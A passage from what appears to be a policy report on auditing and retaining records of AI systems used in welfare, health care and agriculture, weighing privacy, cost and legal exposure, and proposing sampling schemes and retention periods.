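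Frequent audits reduce the need for long retention. If auditors check a sample every month, they should find most common errors well within five years. An agency that has shown for several years that its auditors find problems early would have a good case for keeping records for less time.

### Privacy, cost and legal exposure

The privacy objection is strong. A transcript can identify a patient or an abused child even if it doesn't name them, and agencies can release records by accident, as Rotterdam did. One safeguard is to give different people different levels of access.

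| Who | What they can see |
|---|---|
| The public | Error rates with margins, exposure, incident totals and system versions |
| The person affected | The record of their own case |
| Approved researchers | Samples without names, on the agency's computers |
| Auditors and incident investigators | Full records of the cases they are examining |

The agency should delete records automatically when their retention period ends and log every search of those that remain. It should also bar other uses of the records, since it could otherwise use data kept to protect claimants to train its next fraud model. Mackenzie-Gray Scott proposes that public bodies obtain fresh authorization before they use an AI system for a new purpose, and the same rule would suit these records.

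These rules reduce the risk but do not remove it, because a thief or a future government could ignore them. For some conversations, such as those with a domestic-violence service, the danger of keeping a transcript may outweigh its value to investigators. The agency could instead test the system with invented cases and store only the version, time and type of request. It would then be unable to investigate some real failures, but that may be acceptable.

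Cost is a weaker objection to auditing large programmes. SNAP's audits cost about $1,700 a case, based on the lower estimate of their total cost divided by the number of reviews it covers. At that rate, 1,000 audits would cost about $1.7 million, which a national benefits agency can afford but a small city cannot. Cities that use the same system could share an audit, although a shared sample may miss a fault caused by one city's data.

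Simpler checks take far less time. In one state that Chohlas-Wood describes, experienced caseworkers took under five minutes to check a household's recorded income. An agency could run quick checks on many cases and full reviews on a few, as long as it chose both groups at random. The quick checks would miss anything not in the file.

Agencies and suppliers may also worry that better records will help people sue them. In Michigan, the system's log undermined an agency witness's account. A cautious lawyer could conclude that it is safer not to keep logs. Lawmakers could reverse that incentive by requiring courts to presume in the claimant's favour when an agency has failed to keep a required record.

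Near-miss reports need different treatment because they are voluntary and fear of punishment can stop people from filing them. A law could forbid employers and prosecutors from using an honest near-miss report against the person who filed it, while leaving the underlying case records available to anyone harmed. This would do less to encourage reporting of the most serious incidents, where the threat of prosecution remains.

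### Welfare, health and agriculture

In welfare, the audit should separately sample approvals, refusals and people whose benefits have stopped. If a system selects people for investigation, auditors should also check some of those it did not select. The five-year limit fits welfare best, because claimants often learn about a mistake late and may need the record to recover their money.

In **health care**, a hospital should keep the AI's original draft as well as the finished note. For a tool that writes notes from a conversation, the recording is the best evidence of what the patient said, but it is also the most sensitive record. The hospital could ask a random sample of patients for permission to keep their recordings, check the notes against them within a month, and then delete the recordings.

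Clinicians' reports can help auditors decide where to look. Dai and colleagues give the example of a note-taking tool that tends to make mistakes with medicines that patients must take on a schedule. A hospital that saw this pattern could audit more notes about such medicines and warn its doctors in the meantime. It should still audit a random sample of notes to measure the tool's overall error rate.

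India's agriculture ministry could check a random sample of Kisan e-Mitra's answers every month. The effects of crop advice take longer to appear, so the ministry should keep each question and answer, along with the version, date, crop and village, for at least two growing seasons. Researchers could then compare harvests in villages with and without the service. Most of that work does not require farmers' names. Farmers should also be able to report bad advice by phone in their own language, and agronomists should look for clusters of similar complaints before the next planting season.
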